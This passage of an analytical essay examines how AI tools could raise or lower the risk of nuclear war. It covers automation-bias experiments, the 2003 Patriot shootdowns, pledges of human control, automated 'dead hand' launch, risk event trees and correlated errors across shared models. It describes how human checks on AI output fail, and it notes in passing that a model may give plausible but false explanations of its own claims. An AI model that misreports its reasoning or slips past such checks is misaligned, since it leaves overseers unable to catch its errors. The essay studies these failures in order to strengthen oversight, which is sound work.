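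People can also reject sound advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. The navy's inquiry supports at least part of this, because the system's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

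A president could start a nuclear war either by dismissing a correct assessment that an alarm was false or by believing a wrong assessment that it was real.

### Experiments on trust in machines

In a classic experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flight task in which they watched instruments and responded to certain readings. Some students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended actions. The instruments were always right, and the aid was right most of the time. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, while students with only the instruments missed about 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases, even though the instruments contradicted it. In related work, professional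 pilots made the same kinds of error.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger test with a military theme. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got a second opinion from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The opinion was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in it, and 16 per cent for those with the strongest. Horowitz and Kahn infer that novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts trust it about the right amount.

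The results fit that explanation only loosely. The study counted a switch the same way whether the advice was right or wrong, so the curve measures how much the AI influenced people, not how often it misled them. The experts also switched less than the novices, so they may have trusted the AI too little. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so there were very few real experts.

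Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. For comparison, they took 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time they separated right advice from wrong and looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft was enough to settle the question. When the AI was wrong, a cadet had an estimated 8 per cent chance of switching to its answer, and a member of the public had an 18 per cent chance. (The paper's better-known figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they seem to be shares of all the rounds with AI advice, including those in which it was right.)

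The researchers cautiously suggest that West Point's training helps. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers correct against 52 per cent for the public. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups, but the surveys were three years apart, and news about AI in that time could also have contributed to it.

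The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that aversion is far more common than bias. That figure is probably much too high. The public's total of 1,592 trials is about what we would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 per cent ≈ 1,580). In many of those rounds, participants would have answered correctly at once and kept their answer when the AI agreed, so they wouldn't have rejected any advice.

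Language models give reasons in fluent prose, and an aircraft quiz can't test how persuasive those reasons are. A 2025 medical trial in Pakistan offers closer evidence. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, and the others scored about 85. All of the doctors had taken a course on using AI, and they had 75 minutes, or about 12 minutes per case. A president responding to an attack warning would have less time and probably no such training.

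A more accurate tool can make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The better tool may still be safer on average. If a tool errs in 10 per cent of its reports and users catch four-fifths of the errors, 2 per cent of reports mislead someone. If a better tool errs in 1 per cent of its reports and nobody checks them, only 1 per cent mislead someone. But a tool is most likely to fail in an unfamiliar situation such as a real nuclear crisis, and by then its users would have lost the habit of checking.

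### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents during the invasion of Iraq are examples of automation bias in combat. In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and the army's established practice was to rely on the automated settings.

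British investigators found that the Patriot system had misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. A human in the loop approved the shot. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had limited information about other air traffic because the battery's full communications equipment had not arrived. Their training had also encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system.

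The Patriot crew believed they were the target, as a president would during a nuclear attack warning. A false alarm of that kind makes checking seem dangerous, because the missile might arrive before the check is finished. The students in Skitka's experiment faced no such danger and still followed the machine when it was wrong.

### Trusting the machine when it agrees

Participants in these experiments had no stake in one answer over another, but leaders and their advisers usually do. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop at which the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, simulated a nuclear crisis. The participants came from the network's group for younger professionals and included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They received uncertain information and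 the output of AI tools. They accepted the AI output when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it didn't.

A person who behaves like this can make both kinds of mistake in one evening, accepting a wrong report that fits their view and rejecting a right one that doesn't. The AI would never change such a person's mind and could only make them more confident. Pogrebna and Paul did find that the AI sometimes helped by exposing a hidden assumption or leading the group to consider more alternatives. They also report that confident speakers often shaped decisions more than the data did, and that hierarchy can silence dissent. A general who confidently quoted an AI assessment might therefore have more influence than the assessment deserved.

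The workshop is very weak evidence of how common this is. The organisers built the AI tools into the simulation to provoke reflection, and the participants had come to discuss bias, so they were likely to find some. With no similar group working without AI, nobody can tell how much the tools changed. Selective trust can also be reasonable, because a surprising claim needs more evidence than an expected one. To separate good judgement from bias, researchers would have to give some groups correct advice and others wrong advice, as Kahn and colleagues did, and vary whether the advice matched what the group already believed. The finding is plausible mainly because it matches what Jervis and others found, long before AI, about how leaders use evidence.

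### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France, Britain and the United States had submitted a similar document to a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022, according to *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024). The Lima statement covers the decision itself but not the warnings, intelligence reports and lists of strikes on which the decision depends. Saltini and Pan also point out that there is no simple way to verify such promises.

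Congress adopted a related principle in the defence act for fiscal 2025. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes Section 1638 of the act as a call to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The section is a policy statement, with no penalties, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the rule that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This mainly protects the steps after the president has decided, so an AI tool that misinformed the president beforehand would probably not violate it.

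The UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution in December 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. It too urged nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control, but the United States and Russia voted against it. A broader 2023 declaration on military AI, also non-binding, does address automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote a passage from it that urges governments to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits.

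Xi and President Trump returned to the subject at the White House in September 2026. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. Such a channel could help during a nuclear alert. Better communication might have prevented the confusion over the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

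After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch is a major military operation, so the understanding presumably extends the Lima statement to other kinds of attack. But a person can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

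These commitments are worth having because they rule out the worst arrangement, a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own. Meanwhile, armed forces are using AI more. Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of analysing vast streams of data.

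### Four conditions for human control

A person overseeing a machine can stop an error only if they have the authority to refuse, time to think, information that doesn't depend on the machine, and the skill to question its output. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but not the time, independent information or skill. Petrov was better placed in 1983, partly because he had a few minutes to think and good reasons to distrust a new satellite system.

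Nobody can order a US president to launch nuclear weapons, and the president can always wait. The political commitments protect this authority to refuse, which was the condition least in doubt.

In Blair's timetable, the president has only about seven minutes, and would probably spend them comparing strike options instead of asking where each claim came from. Faster analysis might not give the president more time. Kimball worries that armed forces will use AI to work faster, which would endanger human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, asks what human control would mean if events moved so fast that people needed AI to keep up.

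An independent source is even harder to provide, since almost everything the president knows about an attack comes from one conference call. In the alarm that probably dates from June 1980, officers with their own sensor displays soon doubted that the attack was real, while Brzezinski, who had only the telephone, believed it was. AI could also make sources less independent without anyone noticing. Suppose the warning centre, Strategic Command and the secretary of defense's staff all used the same language model to summarise the night's intelligence. If the model made a mistake, all three might repeat it, and the president would hear three officials agree. A second-consent rule would probably not catch such correlated errors, which occur together because they share a cause.

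The president may also lack the skill to question the AI's claims. Some of this skill can probably be taught, if West Point's training explains even part of the cadets' results, but presidents rarely take part in nuclear exercises. An easy improvement would be to plant an AI error in some practice briefings and tell the president afterwards which claim was false. This would provide the kind of quick feedback that corrects overconfidence in weather forecasters. The president would also need practice with error-free briefings, or might learn to reject everything.

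During an attack warning, a president would have full authority but very little time, independent information or relevant practice. Officers in the warning centres have more independent information and practice, but they cannot decide whether to launch. Human control therefore depends largely on whether their doubts reach the president, and a briefing reduced to "high confidence" would leave those doubts out. A president considering first use in a slow crisis could meet all four conditions, because there would be days to ask for the original intercepts and photographs and have someone who had not used the AI tool go through them.

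### Giving up control on purpose

Some governments may want less human control. The best-known example is the Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". If it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership, it was meant to pass launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a bunker. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), someone had to switch the system on before it monitored radiation, ground vibrations and air pressure, and it may still be active in some form.

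Perimeter kept a human in the loop, but in a weak position. The officer would have had the authority to refuse and perhaps some time, but no way to ask anyone outside what had happened. A single accidental explosion that also cut communications with Moscow could have met both of the system's tests. But the system reacted to explosions, not warnings, so neither Petrov's false satellite alarm nor the Norwegian rocket would have triggered it.

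The Soviet dead hand was defensive in purpose. The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs one too. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not, which is plausible because Russia relies less on submarines.

Schwartz and Horowitz are more concerned about an aggressive use of automation. Schelling thought that automatic retaliation made a threat stronger. Automation could also strengthen a threat to start a suicidal nuclear war, because a computer won't hold back because of the consequences unless someone programs it to. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the situation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel is likely to win if the other driver sees it happen.

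Three survey experiments tested this idea with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against his forces. In one version, he decides whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the arrangement.

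The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 British participants. Those who read about the automated threat thought the chance of nuclear use was about 12 percentage points higher and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. The share strongly opposed to joining a NATO attack rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent, although more than 40 per cent of participants still supported joining one. In a second experiment with about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on support for military action was no longer statistically significant.

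The third experiment, with 117 members of the British parliament, had almost the reverse result. The parliamentarians were about 9 percentage points less willing to defy the automated threat, but they put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 per cent in both versions of the story and did not think an accident more likely under automation. They may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or may have thought the machine gave them a better excuse for backing down. They also read both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article for a wider audience, makes the results sound more uniform than they are.

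Survey participants were told as a fact that the system was switched on. A real government would have to persuade its enemy of this, and the enemy might suspect a secret override. A real override would make the system safer but would weaken the threat if the enemy found out. The temptation to automate the threat is dangerous because the threat is believable to the extent that nobody can stop it, even during a false alarm. If the Soviet Union had connected such a system to its satellites in 1983, it could have launched missiles when sunlight on clouds set off a false alarm.

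Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has not publicly committed to human control. Some counts of the countries that have made this commitment include Russia, probably because of looser statements. This is not evidence that Russia is planning an automated launch system, and the researchers firmly oppose building one. But the experiments give a reason to care about how precisely governments word their promises, since a leader who wanted to threaten automated launch would first have to break them.

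### Reviews, labels and a limit on the risk

For governments that want to keep control, researchers and campaigners have proposed several safeguards against AI errors. They would catch different mistakes.

| Safeguard | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | Several offices that unknowingly rely on one AI tool; outdated target records | A new false statement in the middle of a crisis |
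| Labels on claims that came from AI | A hallucination, if the reader has time to check the source | A sensor's false alarm; an important fact that the AI left out |
| Numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch | A design with too few independent checks | A particular false report; any failure that nobody thought to include |

Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic examinations of everything that could lead to an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, wants every nuclear-armed state to carry them out with AI in mind. It warns that reviewers could usually assume that a system works as designed and can be tested adequately, but that both assumptions may be wrong for AI. Commercial firms build the leading models, and most of their staff don't understand nuclear operations, and many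 nuclear officers don't understand the models.

A review of this kind could have revealed, before the alarms of 1979 and 1980, that NORAD lacked the test centre and the display. For AI tools, the most useful result of a review might be a list of the reports and briefings that each tool affects. The list would soon be out of date because developers replace their models every few months, so a military that adopted a new model would need to repeat at least part of the review before relying on it.

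Labels would work during a crisis, when a review is no longer possible. In the Chinese ship case, officials found the error after discovering that an analyst had used AI. But the West Point experiment suggests that the word "AI" has little effect by itself. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds when the advice came from an AI and in 6.1 per cent when it came from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. They responded more to how thoroughly the source had been tested, switching in 8.5 per cent of rounds after extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. A useful label would therefore state how reliable the tool has been on similar questions and whether a person has checked the claim against the original evidence.

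Labels could also do harm. If leaders trust AI selectively, as the workshop participants did, a president who wanted to strike could use the label to dismiss a correct warning that the evidence was weak. The safest rule might be to require a human to check any AI claim that supports an attack, and to apply less scrutiny to claims that favour waiting. This deliberate bias would be reasonable only if the country could still retaliate after waiting.

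Saltini and Pan propose a limit on the risk itself, borrowed from nuclear power regulation. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a target for reactors of less than one large release of radioactive material in a million years of operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that countries could agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year, whatever mix of people and machines they use. Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram that traces a failure through each safeguard that might stop it.

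Their example begins with an AI system that hallucinates threat data. With invented numbers, suppose that this happens once a year, that an automatic check misses 1 such error in 100, and that a president who received the false warning would launch 1 time in 10. For the officers who review the data, a rough guess is that they would miss 8 in 100, the rate at which the cadets accepted wrong advice. The yearly risk is then

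1 × 0.01 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.00008,

or 1 in 12,500, which is 800 times the proposed limit. If the automatic check used the same language model and so missed half of the errors, the risk would rise to 1 in 250. Nobody should take these figures as estimates of the real danger. They do illustrate why keeping a human in the loop isn't enough by itself, and how much protection a country could lose by using one model for two jobs.

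A government can also use the tree to compare remedies. A better model would reduce the first number, and training officers would reduce the third. Ending launch on warning could reduce the last number more than either of those remedies.

No one could confirm that a country had met the proposed limit, which is a serious weakness. Nuclear-armed states have gone about 80 years without an accidental launch, but even if the risk had been 3.7 per cent every year, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of such a record. Experience therefore can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 from one hundreds of thousands of times greater. The estimate would have to come from the event tree, and the least certain numbers in it would be those for human behaviour. Saltini and Pan accept that human and organisational factors are hard to quantify, and that governments may be unable to calculate the risk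 with any confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would reveal how little a promise of human control guarantees.

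## Whether AI errors add to human error or change the risk in kind

Saltini and Pan's event tree includes AI error as one more probability to multiply. This is right if AI only changes how often familiar failures occur, but it would miss the danger if AI caused failures that nobody had thought to include.

AI adds to the existing risk if familiar failures become more frequent or people catch fewer of them. For example, analysts have always misread some intercepted messages. If language models led to five misreadings for every one today, the danger would grow, but the old remedies, such as hiring more people to check the originals, would still work. AI changes the risk in kind if it creates failures that existing checks can't detect because their designers never planned for them. A second reader can't correct the first if both rely on the same faulty summary and neither knows it is faulty.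 Hiring a third person to read that summary wouldn't help, so an intelligence service would need a different kind of check.

AI may also lower the risk by preventing human mistakes or helping people notice them. All three effects could occur in one country at the same time. For example, better software might make satellite warnings more reliable while a chatbot filled analysts' inboxes with doubtful reports.

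### The case that AI adds little

False alarms, drunk presidents and misread signals all predate modern AI. Anyone who concludes from this that AI adds little danger must also assume that governments will leave the launch decision to people, and that AI errors will have to get past the same officers and procedures that already deal with human errors.

Writing in AI Frontiers, Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, defends the assumption that humans will decide whether to launch. He argues that leaders are too sure of their own judgement to give the most important choice of their lives to a machine, and that autocrats are even less willing to do so. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He also sees little military need for AI in this role, because nuclear targets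 are usually large and chosen in advance, whereas conventional forces want AI to find and hit moving targets within minutes.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives reasons to expect the checks to work. Armed forces want their systems to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control of their weapons. Tired, angry and badly trained people also make deadly mistakes, some of which software might prevent. Horowitz presents these arguments as one side of a debate that nobody can settle yet, because armed forces have only begun to add AI to nuclear systems.

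A commenter on Singer's essay made the good objection that a leader who would never hand the launch decision to an AI might still consult one that seemed to know more than any human. Singer is probably right that no leader would blindly follow such advice against their own judgement. But participants in the European Leadership Network's simulated crisis accepted AI output when it supported their judgement, and a leader would not resist bad advice that agreed with their own view.

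AI can also influence a launch decision without a formal role in nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But a president relies on intelligence analysis to decide whether an enemy is about to attack. The assumption about human decisions is well supported, but the argument depends mostly on whether the old checks work.

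### The Iraqi weapons estimate of 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, and had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded the following March and found none of this. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry, states that "these assessments were all wrong". Human analysts wrote the estimate without chatbots, but it had several of the faults that people now associate with AI.

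The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) faults the agencies for misplaced confidence, because they presented what their analysts thought as what they knew. The analysts could reasonably suspect that Iraq had kept some old chemical and biological weapons, but they wrote that it "has" them. They were more cautious in their judgement about Iraq's nuclear programme, to which they attached only "moderate confidence". Most agencies based that judgement on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which they thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that these tubes were for rockets too, analysts called it a cover story, and by that reasoning no evidence could have proved them wrong.

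The agencies also lost track of where their information came from. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball supplied nearly all of their intelligence on mobile biological weapons laboratories, and he had made it up. German intelligence handled him and the CIA had no access to him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The WMD Commission found a similar problem in the president's daily intelligence briefing, where repeated articles on a topic seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source.

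Information from another known fabricator stayed in use because no general rule required the agencies to recall such reports. The Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004) reproduces the committee's press release, which describes a "layering effect" in which analysts based new judgements on old ones but left out the earlier doubts. Secretary of State Colin Powell then told the United Nations that Iraq had biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he relied on CIA information that came mainly from Curveball. Some intelligence officials already had serious doubts about Curveball, but nobody told Powell.

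The Iraq case supports the claim that AI's faults are old, since people produced confident falsehoods and lost track of their origins without software. It also gives reason to doubt that the old checks are enough. The agencies had procedures for challenging a consensus, including "red teams" (groups whose job is to attack an analysis) and official devil's advocates, but the senators found that nobody had used them.

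But a faulty language model's errors could be harder to withdraw than 100 reports from one defector, which someone could have found. The model might affect thousands of summaries, and Shanahan warns that its output can enter wider assessments without attribution, so nobody would have a list of what to withdraw. There was also time to correct the Iraq estimate. United Nations inspectors returned to the country in November 2002 and found evidence against the estimate four months before the invasion, though analysts discounted what they found. In an attack warning, even people willing to consider such evidence might not have time.

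### More reports and weaker checking

Singer agrees that people, not machines, will start any nuclear war, but he argues that AI makes them more likely to do so. People misjudge their rivals and make bad decisions when rushed. AI adds to the rivalry, confusion and time pressure without making people correspondingly better at coping with them, so they would make more of the usual human mistakes.

Singer thinks governments are likely to exaggerate the abilities of an enemy's AI systems, because they can't count them as they can count missiles. In the 1950s, Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist, and Singer thinks this belief contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. He also worries about boost-glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to steer around sensors and could leave a leader less than ten minutes to respond. During the Cuban crisis,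 American officials considered some of their most dangerous ideas in the first days and had time to discard them.

These examples are evidence that rivalry and haste are dangerous, but weaker evidence that AI errors will make them more so. The missile gap arose without AI, and a boost-glide weapon shortens the time to decide even if all the software works perfectly. AI could multiply human error more directly by increasing the number of reports that people have to check. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation imagines Stanislav Petrov with a modern AI tool in 1983, facing dozens of simultaneous alerts, all marked high confidence. He would then have lost one of his reasons for doubting the alarm, which was the small number of missiles it reported.

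So a more accurate tool could still increase the danger. The table uses invented numbers for urgent reports that might justify a serious step, such as raising nuclear readiness or boarding a foreign ship.

| | Urgent reports per year | Share that are false | Share of false reports that officials act on | Wrongful actions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| AI, with the same number of reports and equally good checking | 100 | 5% | 1% | 0.05 |
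| AI, with more reports and equally good checking | 300 | 5% | 1% | 0.15 |
| AI, with more reports and weaker checking | 300 | 5% | 2% | 0.3 |

In each row, the last number is the product of the first three. AI halves the share of false reports, but in the bottom row officials take a wrongful action about once every three years instead of once every ten. To return to one every ten years with that many reports and such weak checking, the share of false reports would have to fall below 1.7 per cent. If AI only made the existing 100 reports more accurate, wrongful actions would be half as common. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a tool makes a country safer. The table also leaves out any benefit from true warnings that people would have missed without AI.

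The share of false reports that officials act on may change over time. Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and about the right amount once they have experience with it. He thinks the early period is the most dangerous, because armed forces may be enthusiastic enough to install a tool that isn't yet reliable. Distrust can also do harm, as it probably did to the Union army in the American Civil War, when leading generals kept to familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available.

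Horowitz's last stage may be hard to reach with language models. Developers replace the models every few months, and officers who had learned where one tends to fail might find that the next one fails in different places. Most officers would also never see a real nuclear attack warning, so they would have to gain experience from exercises and ordinary work.

### Errors that old checks might miss

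Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI brings a new kind of error. Societies have designed their checks around patterns in human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because tired dealers slip up, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. People mostly go wrong at the limits of their knowledge, make several mistakes on the same subject, get worse when they are tired and often admit that they don't know. Language models can make mistakes on any subject, easy or hard, and state them as confidently as they state correct answers. If so, checks designed for human mistakes will miss some of the mistakes that AI makes.

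Suppose an AI tool correctly tells an officer the range and fuel type of an obscure missile. A human expert who knew those details would be unlikely to mistake the country that launched it for a neighbouring one, so the officer might not check which country the tool named. But a correct answer to a hard question is weaker evidence that a language model has answered an easy one correctly than it would be for a human expert.

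Schneier and Sanders concede that people share some of the models' strange behavior. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, as they do people's answers in opinion polls. Curveball was confident but wrong, and so were the analysts who believed him. Models have also improved since the essay appeared in January 2025, and the best ones now guess much less often when they lack an answer. But they still sometimes get easy questions wrong, and rarer mistakes aren't necessarily easier to predict. Erratic errors are therefore a real change for checks that depend on a source's reputation, but they make no difference to an officer who compares every important claim with the original evidence.

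Speed seems less new, since submarine missiles could already leave a president only a few minutes. Shanahan has a more unusual worry, that several AI systems working together could behave in ways nobody programmed or expected. Singer adds that the AI systems of two hostile armed forces may first interact in a real crisis, because neither side will reveal in advance what its systems can do. The sociologist Charles Perrow described an older version of this danger in his theory of "normal accidents", which Sagan later applied to nuclear weapons. There is no record of what Shanahan and Singer describe happening, so it can't count for much yet, but it would be hard to test for in peacetime.

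Responsibility was already unclear in 2002. The WMD Commission blamed the Defense Department's collectors for failing to vet Curveball, CIA analysts for relying on stories that fit their beliefs, and senior officials for not passing on the doubts. With AI, there may also be nobody to question. An interrogator could have pressed Curveball for details, but a language model asked to explain a false claim may give a plausible reason unrelated to why it made the claim. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that people generally can't tell from a model's internal numbers how it reached a conclusion.

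American policy requires a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Scharre and Depp ask whether an officer could satisfy this rule by just passing on an algorithm's recommendation, or would have to understand the data and reach their own judgement. If passing it on is enough, a general could recommend a strike that no human had thought through. Presidents have long received bad advice from generals, but until now they could at least ask the general for the reasoning.

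AI could also replace the people who might object to an order. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that officers help protect armed forces from corrupted orders because they can question, delay or refuse them. If obedient machines replace those officers, a hacker, a plotter or a faulty AI system at the top could control much of the force. The danger grows as the number of people in the chain of command falls, well before all of them have been replaced.

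Torges is mainly concerned with conventional forces, and he recommends nuclear command as a model for protecting them. Nuclear command uses authentication codes, limits what any one unit can do and, in some countries, requires more than one person's consent. He expects commanders to welcome codes and limits, which protect their control, but to resist needing a second person's consent, which restricts it. The long debate over the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch supports his prediction.

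An American launch order already depends on the judgment of one person, the president, and automating the launch crews' work would remove only a weak safeguard. Automating the work of warning centres and intelligence offices would be a greater loss, because officers there who doubted false alarms have kept them from being passed on.

### One model behind several reports

The false attack warning of 1979 was an early case of correlated errors. The command centres' screens matched only because they were all displaying the same simulation, and officers needed separate sensor data to recognise the mistake.

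Lin thinks that an AI system combining all the warning data in 1979 would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains the data expected in an attack. Someone had to look beyond those data to see that they were false. Whether he is right depends on where the system would have got its data. It could not have detected the error using only data from the computer running the simulation. If it had also received data directly from the satellites and radars, it might have detected the contradiction sooner than the officers did.

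Extending the two-sensor calculation from the history of false alarms shows how much this matters. With those invented numbers, a satellite warning in peacetime had about a 1 per cent chance of being real, and an independent radar warning raised that to about 91 per cent. Suppose now that one AI system processes both sets of data before anyone sees them. The system still recognises 99 per cent of attacks in each, but when it mistakes something harmless in the satellite data for an attack, it makes the same mistake with the radar data half the time.

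| How often the second warning repeats a false first one | Double warnings during real attacks | False double warnings | Chance that a double warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 (independent) | about 980 | about 100 | about 91% |
| 1 time in 100 | about 980 | about 1,000 | about 49% |
| Half of the time | about 980 | about 50,000 | about 2% |

An officer who assumed the warnings were independent would put the chance of an attack at 91 per cent, when it was actually 980 in 50,980, or about 2 per cent. The second warning would have added almost no evidence. Even if the system repeated only one in a hundred of its false alarms, the chance of an attack would be no better than even.

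If both channels used the same AI system, the absence of a second warning would still be evidence of a false alarm. If the satellites indicated an attack and the radar channel did not, the chance that the attack was real would be about 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for independent channels. Officers should therefore treat disagreement between the channels as almost as strong a sign of a false alarm as before and give agreement very little weight, but they could do this only if they knew that the system was shared.

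Researchers call many organisations' reliance on the same model "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared method can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave all of them worse off, because it fails everywhere at once. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of organisations that share a model as perfectly correlated. That would be too strong for language models, which can give different answers to the same question. But the middle row of the table shows that a model can do damage without repeating every mistake.

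Using AI models from different companies to check each other may not work as well as using different kinds of sensor, because models often give the same wrong answers. Scharre and Depp suggested in 2024 that the United States might require a "dual algorithm" check by two AI systems with different designs and different training data, just as it requires two kinds of sensor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

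Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. The two most accurate models might therefore be a poor choice for checking each other. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

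The 60 per cent figure covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it does not mean that a second model would repeat 60 per cent of the first one's errors. The models are also old now, and none of the questions concerned missile warnings. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the more basic objection that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard, without depending on one another in any meaningful way.

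This matters for understanding the models, but it is little help to an officer, who can't tell whether a given question is hard. A hard question makes both checks more likely to err at the same time. Satellites and radars protect against this because what is hard for one is usually easy for the other. Two language models reading the same ambiguous intercept lack that protection, however different their designs. The second check needs different evidence, because a different algorithm isn't enough.

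Shared sources of error therefore predate AI, but AI could introduce them in places where people now assume they are getting separate opinions. Officers in 1980 could discover that the faulty display data came from one computer. If three offices each bought a different AI product, they might not know that all three ran on the same underlying model.

### How AI could lower the risk

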